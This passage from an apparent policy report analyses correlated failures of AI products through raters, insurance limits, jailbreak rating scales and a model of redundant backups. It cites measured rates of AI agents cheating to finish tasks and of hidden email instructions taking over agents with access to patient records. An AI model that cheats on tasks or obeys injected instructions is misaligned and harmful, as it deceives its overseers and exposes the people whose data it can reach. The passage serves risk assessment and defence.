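Varied tests make it less likely that every rater misses the same fault. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the company's safety index combines four public evaluations, which other raters can also adopt, with one of its own. The security company Gray Swan writes all its own benchmarks and keeps the questions private, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. As with the coding and mathematics benchmarks, developers can train on public questions, but outsiders can't check private ones for mistakes.

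A hidden test with rotating items can avoid part of both problems. A rater with 1,000 private items could replace 200 of them every quarter and publish the ones it retires. Each item would stay in use for 15 months, and outsiders could then check it for mistakes. If an item costs $500 to write and review, the new ones would cost $400,000 a year. The rater would also need to keep a few items longer, to tell whether a score had changed because of the product or the questions.

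When raters use different tests, their ratings are harder to compare, and a seller can more easily shop for the rater whose test suits its product. Assigning raters to sellers would reduce this shopping, but it would not make raters independent if they all hired the same contractor or used the same AI model to grade answers. A rater could also disclose its contractors and grading models in a list of components for the rating itself.

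### How insurers limit accumulated losses

Insurers have a direct interest in shared failures because they pay for them. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee in July 2025, Kalinich (2025), of the insurance broker Aon, warned that traditional policies weren't designed for machines that act on their own. Reinsurance News quotes him as saying that insurance relies on "uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools". He thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's faulty AI agent, but not a supplier's failure that causes a thousand losses at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. At $10 million each, a thousand losses would total $10 billion.

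Kalinich also co-wrote a 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which describes a severe event with about $100 billion in direct losses. This is a scenario, not a forecast, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The report also estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in conventional policies that don't mention it. Some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The company behind the report has a commercial interest in the subject because its business is certifying AI agents.

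Some insurers have responded by excluding AI altogether. WR Berkley has proposed to bar claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even where it is a minor part of a product. AIG asked regulators for permission to use exclusions but said it had no immediate plans to use them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has produced three generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* says they took effect in January 2026. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) reported on 3 December that cyber insurance exclusions that would leave the victim of an AI agent's attack without cover are still uncommon.

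An exclusion removes the insurer's exposure to a shared fault, but it also removes cover for isolated mistakes that the insurer could easily afford. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen considers operational errors with clear causes and limited losses insurable, and instead recommends low policy limits and prices based on scenarios, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

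Munich Re limits its cover for errors by AI models to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* warns that an AI system can repeat a single error across many decisions. A policy limit caps the insurer's loss when all those decisions belong to one client, but it doesn't cap the total when many clients use the same faulty model. Twenty clients with $50 million of cover each could cost the insurer $1 billion.

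To control that total, an insurer must record which model each client uses and limit the number of clients per model. The right limit is not obvious. Suppose the insurer spreads its twenty products evenly over several unrelated models, and half of each product's 5% risk still comes from a fault in its model.

| Products per model | Five or more fail in a year | Fifteen or more fail in a year |
|---|---|---|
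| 20 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 4.4% | Practically 0% |
| 2 | 1.2% | Practically 0% |
| 1 | 0.26% | Practically 0% |

An insurer that covers twenty products and can pay for four failures is more likely to exceed its reserves if it allows only four products per model than if all twenty use one model. Five models have about five times as many chances of a shared fault as one model does, and once a fault has stopped four products, one more failure anywhere is more than the insurer can pay for. But the limit almost eliminates the risk of losing nearly every product, which may matter more to a reinsurer or a government.

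*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the US think-tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes that the federal government prepare a backstop, modelled on the US scheme for nuclear accidents, for correlated AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. It puts a federal database of AI incidents first, because its other proposals depend on data on the frequency and size of losses. If each entry named the base model and the host, raters could also use the database to estimate failure correlations.

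### A common scale for jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a scale that rates weaknesses instead of systems. Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, released in November 2026, grades jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks, whichever company made the model. Each jailbreak gets four scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing models and tools |
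| Capability scope | How many kinds of attack it works for |
| Ease of deployment | How little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it |
| Ease of discovery | How easily an attacker can find it |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how much the other three can change the rating. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Kumari adds in *Explained* that the Forum will test this first version against different jailbreaks.

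None of the four scores counts how many models a jailbreak affects. The scope score comes closest, but it counts types of attack. A similar draft that Anthropic published in July doesn't count models either, since it uses "breadth" to mean the number of targets, tasks or attack types.

Measuring the gain over existing tools could even lower the rating of a widespread weakness. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming nothing else could find the flaw then, but it would score zero today because every scanner can. This method makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix one model. But if attackers can already use a technique on four companies' models, a rater might count those models as existing tools and give the technique a low score when it also works on a fifth.

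An alternative scale, the *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* from the security programme 0din, does count models. It bases 25% of a jailbreak's score on the share of vendors affected and 15% on the share of models. The rest depends on how many subjects the jailbreak works for and how good the harmful answers are. A jailbreak that works for two subjects out of three and gives answers of 80% quality scores 4.9 out of 10 if it affects one model out of 31 and one vendor out of five, and 8.4 if it affects them all. The Forum could keep its own scale and add a line to each rating, such as "works on models from four of the five vendors tested".

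### When a worse system makes a safer set

All these remedies may lead a buyer to choose more varied products, and the different product is often a worse one. Suppose the hospital group's main scan reader has a chance *p* of failing in a year. It can buy a similar backup with the same *p* and a failure correlation of *r*, or a different one with a higher failure probability, *q*, and a lower correlation, *s*. The chance that both products fail is

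- with the similar backup: *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)
- with the different backup: *pq* + *s* · √(*p*(1 − *p*) · *q*(1 − *q*))

The varied pair is safer if the second expression is smaller. When the different backup fails independently of the main product, so that *s* is 0, the condition becomes

*q* < *p* + *r*(1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the chance that the similar backup fails in a year when the main product has failed. Those are the only years in which the hospital needs a backup, so a product that fails often but at other times can still be the better choice. With a *p* of 1% and an *r* of 0.3, the different backup can be much worse on its own:

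| Correlation of the different backup, *s* | It makes the pair safer if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.7% |
| 0.1 | 6.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.1% |
| 0.3 | 1% |

The allowance shrinks quickly as *s* rises, so the buyer needs a good estimate of the correlation before accepting a much less reliable product.

In the agent experiments in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the failures of two agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.92. The results for agents from different vendors imply a correlation of about 0.6 if each agent fails on 38% of its tasks. With these rough figures, replacing the second agent with one from another vendor would make joint failure less likely even if the new agent failed on up to about 55% of tasks. The two correlations come from different set-ups, so the true limit could be well below 55%.

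Models can also differ widely in quality. Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks and found rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The results come from 25 test scenarios and are not failure rates in a hospital, but a buyer who chose a model only because it was different could end up with one near the bottom of the list. The developer's name is a poor guide, since Gray Swan measured a rate of 8.0% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon.

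The condition also applies only where one working product is enough. If an attacker needs just one product to fail, adding a weak product makes the set more dangerous, however much it differs from the others. The research organisation FAR.AI measures how much it costs an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models, and argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model.

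Suppose two of the hospital's products read incoming email and can open patient records. In Gray Swan's tests, hidden instructions took over Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If these rates held in the hospital and both products ran on Argon, an attacker would get into one or both of them at most 4.6% of the time. If the hospital moved one product to Nemotron for variety, the attacker would succeed at least 94.3% of the time. The hospital group could reasonably want different models for its two scan readers but the same well-protected model for every product that reads email.
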